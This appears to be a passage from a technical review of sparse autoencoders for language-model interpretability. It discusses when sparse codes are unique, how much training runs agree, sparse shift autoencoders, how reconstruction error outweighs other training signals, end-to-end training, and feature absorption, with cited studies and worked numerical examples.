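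Their framework reproduces a classic result from 1994 that doesn't require sparsity. The data determine the features if the mixing is linear, the features are independent, and at most one of them is normally distributed. But the result holds only when there are no more features than dimensions. In superposition there are more, which is why SAEs need sparsity.

### When sparse codes are unique

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that sparsity can be enough. The proof assumes that each data point is an exact weighted sum of at most k directions from a set of m, and that different combinations of up to k directions and strengths always give different points (the spark condition). Given enough examples, any set of m directions that can rebuild every data point using at most k of them must be the original set, up to order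 and scale.

When k = 1, every data point lies on one of m lines through the origin. A dictionary that may use only one direction per point needs a direction along each line, so one example from each line is enough to determine the dictionary. For larger k, the proof uses examples of every possible combination of k directions. If the strengths are random, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough.

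For a dictionary of 4,096 directions, the size that Bricken and colleagues focused on, the number of examples that guarantees uniqueness is about 25 million for k = 2, 46 billion for k = 3 and 10⁵⁵ for k = 20. Bricken and colleagues had eight billion activations. Fewer examples may be enough, and Hillar and Sommer say that their bounds leave room for improvement. But more text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some combinations never occur in language, such as a token that is both a punctuation mark and a word that starts with "a".

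The spark condition is also hard to check. In Squires and Ravikumar's version, sparse codes with at most s active latents are unique if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Ordinary SAEs don't enforce this. Researchers could check a dictionary after training, but an exact check is intractable for large dictionaries, so they would have to use an easier-to-compute bound based on how similar the directions are.

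The standard bound requires every pair of directions to have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2s − 1), which is about 0.026 for s = 20. But among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute similarity of at least 0.041, so no dictionary of this size can pass. The condition may still hold, but this check can't confirm it. Even a successful check would only rule out other dictionaries that also satisfy the condition.

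Many classical guarantees also need nearly perpendicular directions, which network activations may not have. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that a language model may represent related concepts, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, in correlated directions. The proofs above also assume exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

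An SAE can also get the features' strengths wrong even when it has the right directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simplified SAE that has no offsets or L1 penalty and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. The paper assumes that features are independent and that those sharing dimensions point away from one another, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. In this setting, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error.

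In one of their examples, three features have the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly. But the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. A better search wouldn't help, because this answer is exact and uses fewer latents than the true one.

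Cui and colleagues show that these errors vanish as the features become extremely rare, because two features are then almost never active at once and nothing cancels. In that limit, the correct solution is the unique best one for an SAE with one latent for each feature. Real SAEs typically have dozens of latents active on each token, so this limit describes them poorly. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share.

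### The encoder's shortcut

Classical sparse coding searches for the best feature strengths separately for each input, over many steps. An SAE's encoder computes them in one step, and for some dictionaries no encoder of this kind can compute them correctly.

Suppose legal language has direction (1, 0), medical language (0, 1) and insurance language (0.6, 0.8), and each text has only one of these features, at varying strength. For the insurance latent to match its feature's strength whenever the feature is present, its offset must be zero and its weight on at least one of the two coordinates must be positive. It will then also activate on purely legal or purely medical text. A search over the dictionary would avoid this problem, because a single direction reconstructs each activation exactly.

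In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut reduces accuracy. They built artificial 768-dimensional activations from known directions, with about 60 active at a time, and trained SAEs on them. Then they froze each dictionary and searched for the best strengths for each input. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents, the average correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and the explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89. For a TopK SAE of the same size, the correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

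The search helped only where the dictionary was already good. When the data had 12,288 directions, the TopK SAE found few of them, and the correlation stayed at 0.02.

The type of encoder also determines which arrangements of concepts an SAE can capture. Squires and Ravikumar summarise work by Hindupur and colleagues, who describe an encoder as a linear map followed by a move to the nearest point in an allowed set. ReLU allows any non-negative feature strengths, TopK allows at most k of them to be positive, and a newer type called SparseMax requires them to add up to one.

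A single ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept that lies between two others, as insurance does here. TopK with k = 1 can, because it keeps only the largest activation, and the insurance latent's activation is the largest only near its own direction.

### Do separate training runs agree?

If sparsity determined the features and training always found them, SAEs with different random starting weights would learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, choosing the pairs that maximized average cosine similarity, once using the encoders' directions and once using the decoders'. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

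Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents, even though both received the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Two SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had good descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some latents that people would find meaningful.

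Agreement fell when SAEs had more latents in total or more active at a time, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Agreement also seems higher across SAEs of different sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that about 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained.

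Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. If they are right, the best solution could still be unique even though most runs miss it. Its uniqueness would not help much if someone had only one run.

How much two SAEs disagree also depends on how researchers compare them. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire on the same input, and that latents with perpendicular directions can always fire together. Their experiments compared firing patterns and gave more weight to latents with higher average squared strength. On three small language models, the weakest latents, which together carried about 10% of the total squared strength, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement. The strongest latents, which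 carried about half of the total squared strength, accounted for 16–29%. Paulo and Belrose's percentages count every latent equally, so they may overstate how much the dictionaries differ in the parts that matter most for reconstruction.

One response is to reward agreement during training. Paulo and Belrose cite 2024 work by Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. *C²R* also trains SAEs for consistency. This can't correct errors the SAEs share, such as merging two features that always occur together into one latent. Keeping only the latents that reappear in separate runs has the same limitation.

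### Replacing the encoder with a search

Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder causes part of the instability, because inaccurate strengths during training lead to bad updates to the directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It searches for the best strengths for each input under an L1 penalty, then readjusts the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. It also penalises latents that are active on the same input and have very similar directions.

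On artificial activations, ConSDL recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did much worse when there were many directions and some were far rarer than others. Methods whose runs agreed more with each other also recovered more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. This partly supports using agreement to judge dictionaries on real activations. But the artificial features occurred independently and had random directions, which is close to the ideal case for sparse coding.

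On two vision models and two small language models, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs was 0.84, and the correlation between their strengths was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the best type on each measure.

The search alone doesn't explain the improvement. On Pythia-160M, a version without the readjustment or the similarity penalty had an average similarity of 0.29, and 9,767 of its 12,288 latents never fired. Adding the readjustment raised the similarity to 0.84 and left no dead latents, but produced thousands of near-duplicates, which the penalty removed.

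More reproducible latents weren't generally better at marking labelled classes. On 113 language tasks, probes that used a single ConSDL latent scored 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2, while BatchTopK scored 0.73 and 0.75. On one of the vision models, ConSDL did a little better than all the SAEs, scoring 0.52 against 0.49 for the next best. ConSDL's latents also tended to be narrower. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, for things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

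ConSDL needs more computation than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on models with 768-dimensional activations. Their results are good evidence that better training can reduce instability, but ConSDL still relies on sparsity to choose between dictionaries.

### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues change the data instead. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ and others stay the same, without labels showing which ones differ. In one of their examples, both texts describe a round frame, but the frames differ in beauty (pretty or ugly), colour (pink or grey) and texture (matte or metallic).

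The method assumes that a language model represents concepts linearly, so that a text with the concept strengths c has the activation x = Ac. For a second text with strengths c′ and activation x′, the difference is:

x′ − x = A(c′ − c)

Concepts with the same strength in both texts cancel out. If the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (−2, 0), which points along the genetics direction alone even though both texts also have exam style.

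The SSAE encodes this difference as a list of concept changes and decodes the list back into a difference. Both steps are linear apart from fixed offsets, with no ReLU, so a change can be negative. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping the average number of changed concepts below a limit β. Because counts are hard to optimise directly, in practice the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, much like an L1 penalty.

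Joshi and colleagues prove two results about the concepts that change in at least some pairs. The first, which they call linear identifiability, doesn't use sparsity. The concepts' directions must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions. The observed changes must also vary enough to span every combination of these concepts. An autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error then recovers the concept changes up to an invertible remixing. This is the same ambiguity as in the plane, where any M would work.

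The second result adds the sparsity limit, which removes the remixing under three assumptions. First, β equals the true average number of changed concepts. Second, for any two concepts, each sometimes changes while the other stays fixed. Third, for a given set of changing concepts, the sizes of the changes vary continuously. The SSAE then recovers the changes up to order and scale.

For example, three pairs might have the changes (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) in genetics and exam style. The true directions need one, one and two latents to represent them, an average of 4/3. The mixed directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) reconstruct the changes just as well, but they need two latents for every pair, so their average of 2 exceeds the limit. Joshi and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, every mixture raises the average.

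Concepts no longer need to occur separately, but they must sometimes change separately between paired texts. Genetics and exam style may both be present in every text, as long as some pairs differ in only one of them. Every pair can even change all but one of the varying concepts, provided that each concept stays fixed in some pairs. If two concepts always change together, the pairs cannot distinguish them.

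To test the method, Joshi and colleagues used activations from the final layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured how closely each concept label correlated with its matching latent. A score of 1 is perfect. Their comparison included four types of SAE and a linear probe trained with labels:

| Data | SSAE | Best SAE | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
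| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's largest advantage is on correlated concepts, where in theory the pairs should help most, but that test uses single words and only two concepts. On the four sets of more realistic text, the SSAE was only slightly better than the best SAE in most cases, and its score on the biographies varied widely between runs. Using labels gave much better results on three of the four sets.

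The experiments also depart from the theory. The second result assumes as many latents as varying concepts. Nobody knows that number for real text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many latents as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, extra latents considerably lowered the correlation with the labels but improved steering.

### Are the pairs already supervision?

Joshi and colleagues call the pairs a weak form of supervision in their abstract, but they also say the method needs no specially constructed pairs, because one can sample any two prompts from a data set. They tested it on benchmarks of contrastive pairs that people had designed to bring out particular differences, such as sycophancy.

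Random pairs add no outside information, since their differences come from the same activations that an ordinary SAE would use. But in a broad collection of text, two random passages differ in most of the concepts present in either, so nearly every concept in the collection would vary across many pairs. If there are more concepts than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, their directions can't be linearly independent, and the proofs no longer apply.

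The guarantee therefore needs pairs in which only a limited set of concepts ever varies. Building such pairs, or choosing a data set narrow enough to produce them, is a form of weak supervision because it provides information about which differences matter, even though no concept is named. Neighbouring passages might provide related pairs without a curator, because they often share much of their content.

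The choice of pairs also affects whether the latents mark classes or events. If a pair consists of the pea-plant question and a history version that is otherwise the same, whatever is specific to that question largely cancels, and the difference mostly reflects the subject. The difference between two unrelated questions also includes what is specific to each question, which the SSAE can separate from the change of subject only if the two vary independently across other pairs.

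## Why does reconstruction error outweigh other training signals?

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a language model probably represents more features than that. Training therefore leaves some features out, and the reconstruction error largely determines which ones. Researchers can add a second loss term that rewards latents for particular classes. But this term has to lower the loss by more than the worse reconstruction raises it, which is hard if the class is rare.

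### What a missing feature costs

Suppose that an activation is a sum of features whose directions have length one and are nearly perpendicular. If the SAE has no latent for a feature, the reconstruction lacks that feature's contribution. On a token where the feature has strength m, the omission adds about m² to the squared error. On other tokens it adds nothing. If the feature is present on a share p of all tokens, the average cost of leaving it out is

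cost ≈ p × m²

If the strength varies, m² stands for the average squared strength.

Now compare a feature for one common token, such as "the", with a feature for a class, such as genetics. Say that the token feature is present on 2% of tokens with a strength of 5, and the class feature on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 2:

- token feature: 0.02 × 5² = 0.5
- class feature: 0.001 × 2² = 0.004

Leaving out the token feature adds 125 times as much reconstruction error as leaving out the class feature, because the token feature is 20 times as common and its squared strength is 6.25 times as large. If the SAE's remaining error is 20, leaving out the class feature adds 0.02% to it. Using a latent for the class feature instead of the token feature raises the error by 0.496, or about 2.5%.

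The formula treats token features and class features alike, so leaving out a common, strong class feature, such as one for English prose, adds a lot of reconstruction error. With a strength of 2, the genetics feature would have to be present on one token in eight for leaving it out to add as much error as leaving out the token feature.

An L1 penalty widens the gap. With the loss given earlier, the best strength for a latent is m − λ/2, and the latent lowers the total loss by p × (m − λ/2)². If λ is 2, the token latent lowers the loss by 0.32 and the class latent by 0.001, a ratio of 320. Representing a feature weaker than λ/2 doesn't lower the loss, however common the feature is. TopK has a similar effect on tokens where many features are active, since it keeps only the k largest strengths.

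But an SAE with room for thousands of features wouldn't normally have to choose between genetics and "the". It could make room for genetics by replacing its least valuable latent. Suppose that latent marks something present on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 3, so that it reduces the error by 0.0009. Replacing it with a genetics latent lowers the error by a further 0.0031, so reconstruction alone favours representing genetics. A class therefore goes unrepresented only if its p × m² is below that of the least valuable feature the dictionary has room for. A larger dictionary lowers this threshold.

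### Choosing a weight

With an added signal, the loss becomes

total = R + αS

where R is the reconstruction error, S is the added term (lower is better) and α is its weight. Replacing the token latent with the class latent raises R by 0.496, so it pays only if α times the fall in S is larger than 0.496.

Rarity weakens the added signal too. Suppose S measures how much the latents' strengths change from one token to the next and averages 4 per token. A genetics latent can lower S only on tokens about genetics. Even if it reduced S to zero on all of them, the average would fall by 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, so α would have to be more than 124.

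A weight that large would ruin the SAE. If every latent is silent, nothing changes between tokens, so S is zero. Suppose R is then 100, compared with 20 for the working SAE. The working SAE's total loss is 20 + 4α, so the silent SAE has the lower loss once α exceeds 20. At a weight of 20, the genetics latent lowers the loss by at most 0.004 + 20 × 0.004 = 0.084. That is enough to displace many rare features but not the token feature, so in this example no safe weight would let the genetics latent displace the token feature.

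These limits are rough, because training moves in small steps and may never reach the solution with the lowest loss. They also depend on the signal. A signal that rewards both similarity between neighbouring tokens and differences between unrelated ones can have a larger weight, because keeping features inactive doesn't minimise its loss.

A loss weight that suits one model may not suit another. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a loss term for how much the SAE changes the language model's predictions. Reconstruction error was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as this term, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. Karvonen therefore recalculates the weight for every batch so that the two terms are equal, then halves their sum. This keeps the total on the scale of the original error, so any sparsity penalty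 keeps its influence.

In the example above, Karvonen's rule would set α to 20/4 = 5, and the genetics latent would be worth at most 0.024. With the rule, researchers don't have to search for the right weight, but the added signal may still not affect which features the SAE learns. That depends on how much each term changes between dictionaries, not on how large the terms are.

The timing of a penalty also matters, because a ReLU latent that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent its own L1 penalty, which is larger the less active the latent has recently been. If applied from the start, these penalties would permanently shut off latents that happened to be inactive early on, so Chaudhry et al. begin with a uniform penalty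 and phase in the individual ones. They also penalize squared strengths to make training more stable.

On artificial data with strongly overlapping directions, individual penalties without the squared term often made the SAE collapse. The full method left about 41% of latents permanently inactive, while TopK left more than 95% inactive at typical sparsity levels. None of these SAEs had the auxiliary terms that researchers normally use to keep latents active, so TopK would probably do better in practice.

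### Reserving latents for the signal

Researchers can instead apply the added term to a fixed group of latents and train the rest on reconstruction alone. A large weight on that term then can't deactivate the whole dictionary, and the rise in reconstruction error is limited. If an SAE reserves 100 latents, and each feature they displace would have reduced the error by about 0.0009, the error rises by at most about 0.09, or less than 0.5% of 20.

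The reserved latents become easier to turn off, though, because losing all of them worsens reconstruction by only that 0.09. The added signal therefore needs another way to keep them active. It also has to be strong enough to stop them from learning token features, which would still lower the error more. Reconstruction doesn't outweigh the added signal in Temporal SAEs, which use similarity between neighbouring tokens.

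### Common features come first

The artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues can be used to check the formula for how much error a missed feature adds. In the version with unequal frequencies, the rarest features appeared in about 3 samples per million and the most common in about 6 per hundred. The features had similar strengths, so the error from missing one depends almost entirely on its frequency. By the formula, the rarer half of the 3,200 features together account for less than 1% of the total squared strength, so an SAE could miss all 1,600 with hardly any effect on its explained variance. This fits the earlier result that the SAEs recovered almost only common features.

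However, differences in how much error each missing feature adds explain only part of the problem. When all the features were equally common, leaving out any one of them added the same error, yet BatchTopK still missed nearly all of them. With unequal frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the total squared strength. The SAEs that recovered only about that many features still explained about 71% of the variance, so their other latents were probably helping to reconstruct the data along directions that matched no single feature. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every sample leaves less room for such alternatives.

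They also noticed that, on real activations, the loss levels off early in training, while the latents' directions are still close to their random starting points. Their soft-frozen SAE, whose directions had to stay close to those points, reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for a normal SAE. The error formula may partly explain why imprecise directions can do so well. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of c with a feature, the remaining error is p × m² × (1 − c²). At a similarity of 0.8, the latent has already removed 64% of the error. For the genetics feature, finding the exact direction would then reduce the error by only about 0.0014.

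Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, dictionaries recover the most common features first. Let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible then recovers every feature with

p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Strength doesn't appear in this condition because the theorem assumes that all features vary over the same range of strengths. It also assumes that every input has the same number of active features, that the SAE uses this number, and that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others.

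The theorem's guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary 32 times as large would then be guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. More common latents were more likely to reappear in every larger SAE, so larger SAEs seem to keep most of the common features and add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

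Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best matched each labelled class in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average match was best in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. We would expect this if larger dictionaries have room for features whose omission adds less to reconstruction error. However, too tight a limit on active latents can still merge a class with its members.

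Embedding models are an easier case than the layers of a language model, because a vector for a whole text needs fewer features for individual tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites some evidence from language models too. In a study by Templeton and colleagues, how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurred predicted whether SAEs learned a feature for it.

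### What remains in the error

If rare features are missing, the reconstruction error should contain some trace of them. For example, the token "allele" from earlier has the activation (1.5, 0.4). If an SAE represents genetics perfectly but has no latent for words that start with "a", the error is (0, 0.4), which is the activation with its first number set to zero. More generally, if missing features have directions perpendicular to those the SAE has learned, a linear function of the activation can predict their part of the error.

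Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear function of the activations could predict the reconstruction error of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A second linear function predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

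Unlike the predictable part, the part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided that L0 was fixed. New SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on this part alone had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the predictable part. It therefore seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. Even so, both parts of the error worsened the language model's predictions in proportion to their size.

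If the trend continues, part of the error will remain however large the dictionary becomes. This affects rules such as Karvonen's, which sets the added signal's weight in proportion to the total error. If half of an error of 20 is fixed, the rule gives the signal twice the weight it would get from the other half alone. The choice between two dictionaries isn't affected, since both have the same fixed error.

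The analysis doesn't identify the missing features. They could be classes, but they could just as well be rare names or phrases.

### When better reconstruction doesn't give better detectors

Reconstruction error depends on squared strength, so the scale of the activations affects what an SAE learns. Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, looking at a model's readout, the final step that turns an activation into a score for each possible output. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much squared error to the scores as an equal error in the second. An SAE trained on the scores will therefore prioritize the first direction, even if both carry equally important features.

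In a test on artificial data with known features, the average cosine similarity between the true directions and their matched latents fell from 0.91 to 0.51 when the largest and smallest scaling factors differed by a factor of 100. Undoing the scaling before training restored it to 0.91. In a separate experiment, undoing the scaling only in the loss, which reweights the error, raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.63. Undoing it in the SAE's inputs and outputs as well raised the similarity to 0.82, so reweighting the error alone achieved less than half of that improvement.

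Undoing the scaling isn't always right, though. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features directly in the scaled space, training on the scaled data gave a similarity of 0.84, and removing the scaling reduced it to 0.48. To decide whether to undo the scaling, a researcher would have to know which space contains the sparse features, and nobody knows this for real models.

They also trained SAEs on three small language models and tested how well single latents detected labelled classes in three datasets, covering emotions, news topics and film reviews. With two levels of sparsity, this gave 18 settings. Removing the scaling improved reconstruction of the unscaled activations in all 18, but worsened reconstruction of the scores in 17. The choice of where to measure the error can therefore change which SAE reconstructs better.

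For detection, they used 600 labelled texts to choose the best latent for each class and tested it on 1,200 others. They did the same with the raw coordinates of the unscaled activation, which required no SAE. In all 18 settings, the raw coordinates scored higher than the SAEs trained without the scaling, by 0.0002 to 0.18 in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member.

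This result is striking but narrow. The SAEs had only 1,024 latents, and Xiao and Wilson trained them for each dataset on activations from 2,400 texts. The coordinates also came from the directions that the readout uses, rather than being arbitrary neurons. The 18 settings aren't independent, because each raw score appears in two of them. In SAEBench, where the dictionaries were much larger, a single SAE latent did better than a single number from the raw activation.

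Together with the artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues, these experiments show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. They don't show that reconstruction error usually outweighs added signals. That is an inference from the loss function, and it depends on the signal and on how common and strong class features are in real models, which researchers haven't measured in general. Some added signals clearly change what an SAE learns.

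### Measuring error by its effect on the model

One such signal is the effect on the language model's output. Leaving out a feature may add little squared error but change the model's predictions a great deal. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) moved activations by small amounts in random directions and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. Moves of the same length, which count equally in reconstruction error, could differ in their effect on the loss by as much as three orders of magnitude.

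In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) drop the usual reconstruction error. They insert the SAE's output into the language model, run the remaining layers and compare the predictions with those of the original model. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they agree, plus an L1 penalty. The language model stays fixed.

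Leaving out a feature now increases the loss by p × d, where d is the average change in the model's predictions when the feature is removed from inputs where it is present. Suppose that removing the genetics feature changes the predictions by 0.5, but removing the token feature changes them by only 0.01 because the model has already used that information in earlier layers. Leaving out the genetics feature then increases the loss by 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 for the token feature, so the genetics feature takes priority even though it is 20 times rarer.

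Braun and colleagues trained their SAEs on GPT-2 Small. At the same L0, the new loss reduced the damage to the model's predictions by more than half. They also compared three SAEs that did similar damage. The third combined the output loss with the reconstruction error at later layers:

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
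| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Ordinary SAEs thus seem to spend many latents on details that hardly affect the output. But training on the output alone moved the activations in later layers much further from the originals, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. These SAEs also learned quite different features when trained from different random starts. Including the later layers in the loss largely solved both problems, though training still took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

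Olmo and colleagues keep the reconstruction error as the loss but change which latents may take part. Their SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by

z × (1 + β|g|)

where z is the latent's strength, g is the rate at which the model's prediction loss changes along the latent's direction, and β is a weight. A weak latent can therefore be among the k selected if its direction strongly affects the prediction. In the layer they studied most, g was typically 0.00002 to 0.00003. With β at 100,000, the gradient term was therefore two to three times as large as the strength itself. When β was too large, both reconstruction and the model's predictions got worse.

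With 32 active latents, 34% of this SAE's latents were inactive, compared with 43% for ordinary TopK. Its reconstructions did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. The largest difference was in steering. Adding a latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of the words associated with that latent more than five times as much as in ordinary TopK, with less effect on other words. Three human raters found the latents about as interpretable as those of ordinary TopK SAEs, and found latents trained on the output slightly less interpretable.

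These SAEs were small and trained on about 14 million tokens, and the steering test covered individual words rather than classes. Using the SAE also requires a forward and backward pass through part of the language model, though this caused no significant slowdown on GPT-2. Because the prediction loss depends on the token that actually comes next, the word after "allele" can affect which latents are active on "allele".

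Karvonen reduced the compute needed to use the model's output by training the SAE on reconstruction error first and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical training run. This reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20–50%. It usually matched or exceeded training on both terms from the start, in about half the time, but it did worse when only 20 latents were active.

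Other small corrections, such as adding a simple linear step after the SAE, gave much of the same benefit. Combining them with the KL training added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. If so, these SAEs may already have learned many of the features that matter to the output, and Braun and colleagues' results don't mean those features were missing.

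On SAEBench, the extra training to match the model's output improved SAEs with an L1 penalty on sparse probing and RAVEL but made them worse at removing spurious correlations. So matching the output more closely doesn't reliably separate concepts. This training also gives little weight to a class that the model represents but rarely uses to predict the next token.

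## Why do features for broad classes get lost?

An SAE leaves out some classes because they are rare, so omitting them adds little reconstruction error. But it can also lose part of a common class for which it already has a latent. If a narrower latent can replace the broad one on some inputs, turning off the broad latent on those inputs leaves one fewer latent active without reducing reconstruction accuracy. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

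### "Starts with S" and "short"

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent along each direction reconstructs this activation using two active latents, each with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, (0.71, 0.71) at unit length, it can reconstruct (1, 1) alone with a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as exact, but the number of active latents falls from two to one and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short". Encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this, giving 0 for "short" and 1 for another S word with the activation (1, 0). The latent's decoder direction is still (1, 0), so it looks like a correct latent for the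 whole class.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove that if the "short" latent takes over any share of the "starts with S" direction, the reconstruction can stay exact while the L1 penalty falls, and the penalty falls further as the share grows. (They don't rescale the merged direction to length one, so in their proof the penalty falls from 2 to 1.) TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but the latent freed this way can represent something else, which lowers the reconstruction error. A BatchTopK SAE showed the same pattern on artificial data.

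In one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma 2 models, a latent detected words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Deleting the second latent made the language model much less confident about the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the letter from this latent.

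Chanin and colleagues use the term "partial absorption" for cases where the broad latent still fires when the narrow feature is present, but more weakly. In one toy model, the strength of the broad feature varied slightly, and its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the narrow feature was also present. In another, the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, and the broad latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

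Latents for specific events could absorb features for broad classes in the same way. If a latent for the pea-plant question also encoded the genetics direction, the genetics latent would not fire on that question. It would still fire on other texts, so this failure would not be visible in its strongest examples.

### Splitting

Absorption differs from splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Together they cover all tokens that start with the letter, so a researcher who knows about both latents can still find every such token.

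Splitting does more damage when a class breaks into many pieces. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima calls this fragmentation and gives "female names" and "words in quotes" as examples of concepts that a small SAE represents with one latent and a large SAE with many. Someone with labels can group these latents back together, but without labels it may not be obvious that they belong together.

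### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption, researchers have to know where a latent should have fired. First letters are a convenient test because the spelling of each token supplies its label. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise first letters from the activations, then took these steps for each letter:

1. They found the latents that represent the letter. To allow for splitting, they added another latent if it raised a sparse probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. The second latent for "L" raised it by about 0.08, while a second latent for "N" added less than 0.01.
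2. They collected the tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
3. They estimated how much deleting each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. They counted a token as absorbed if the most important latent had an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next one, and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

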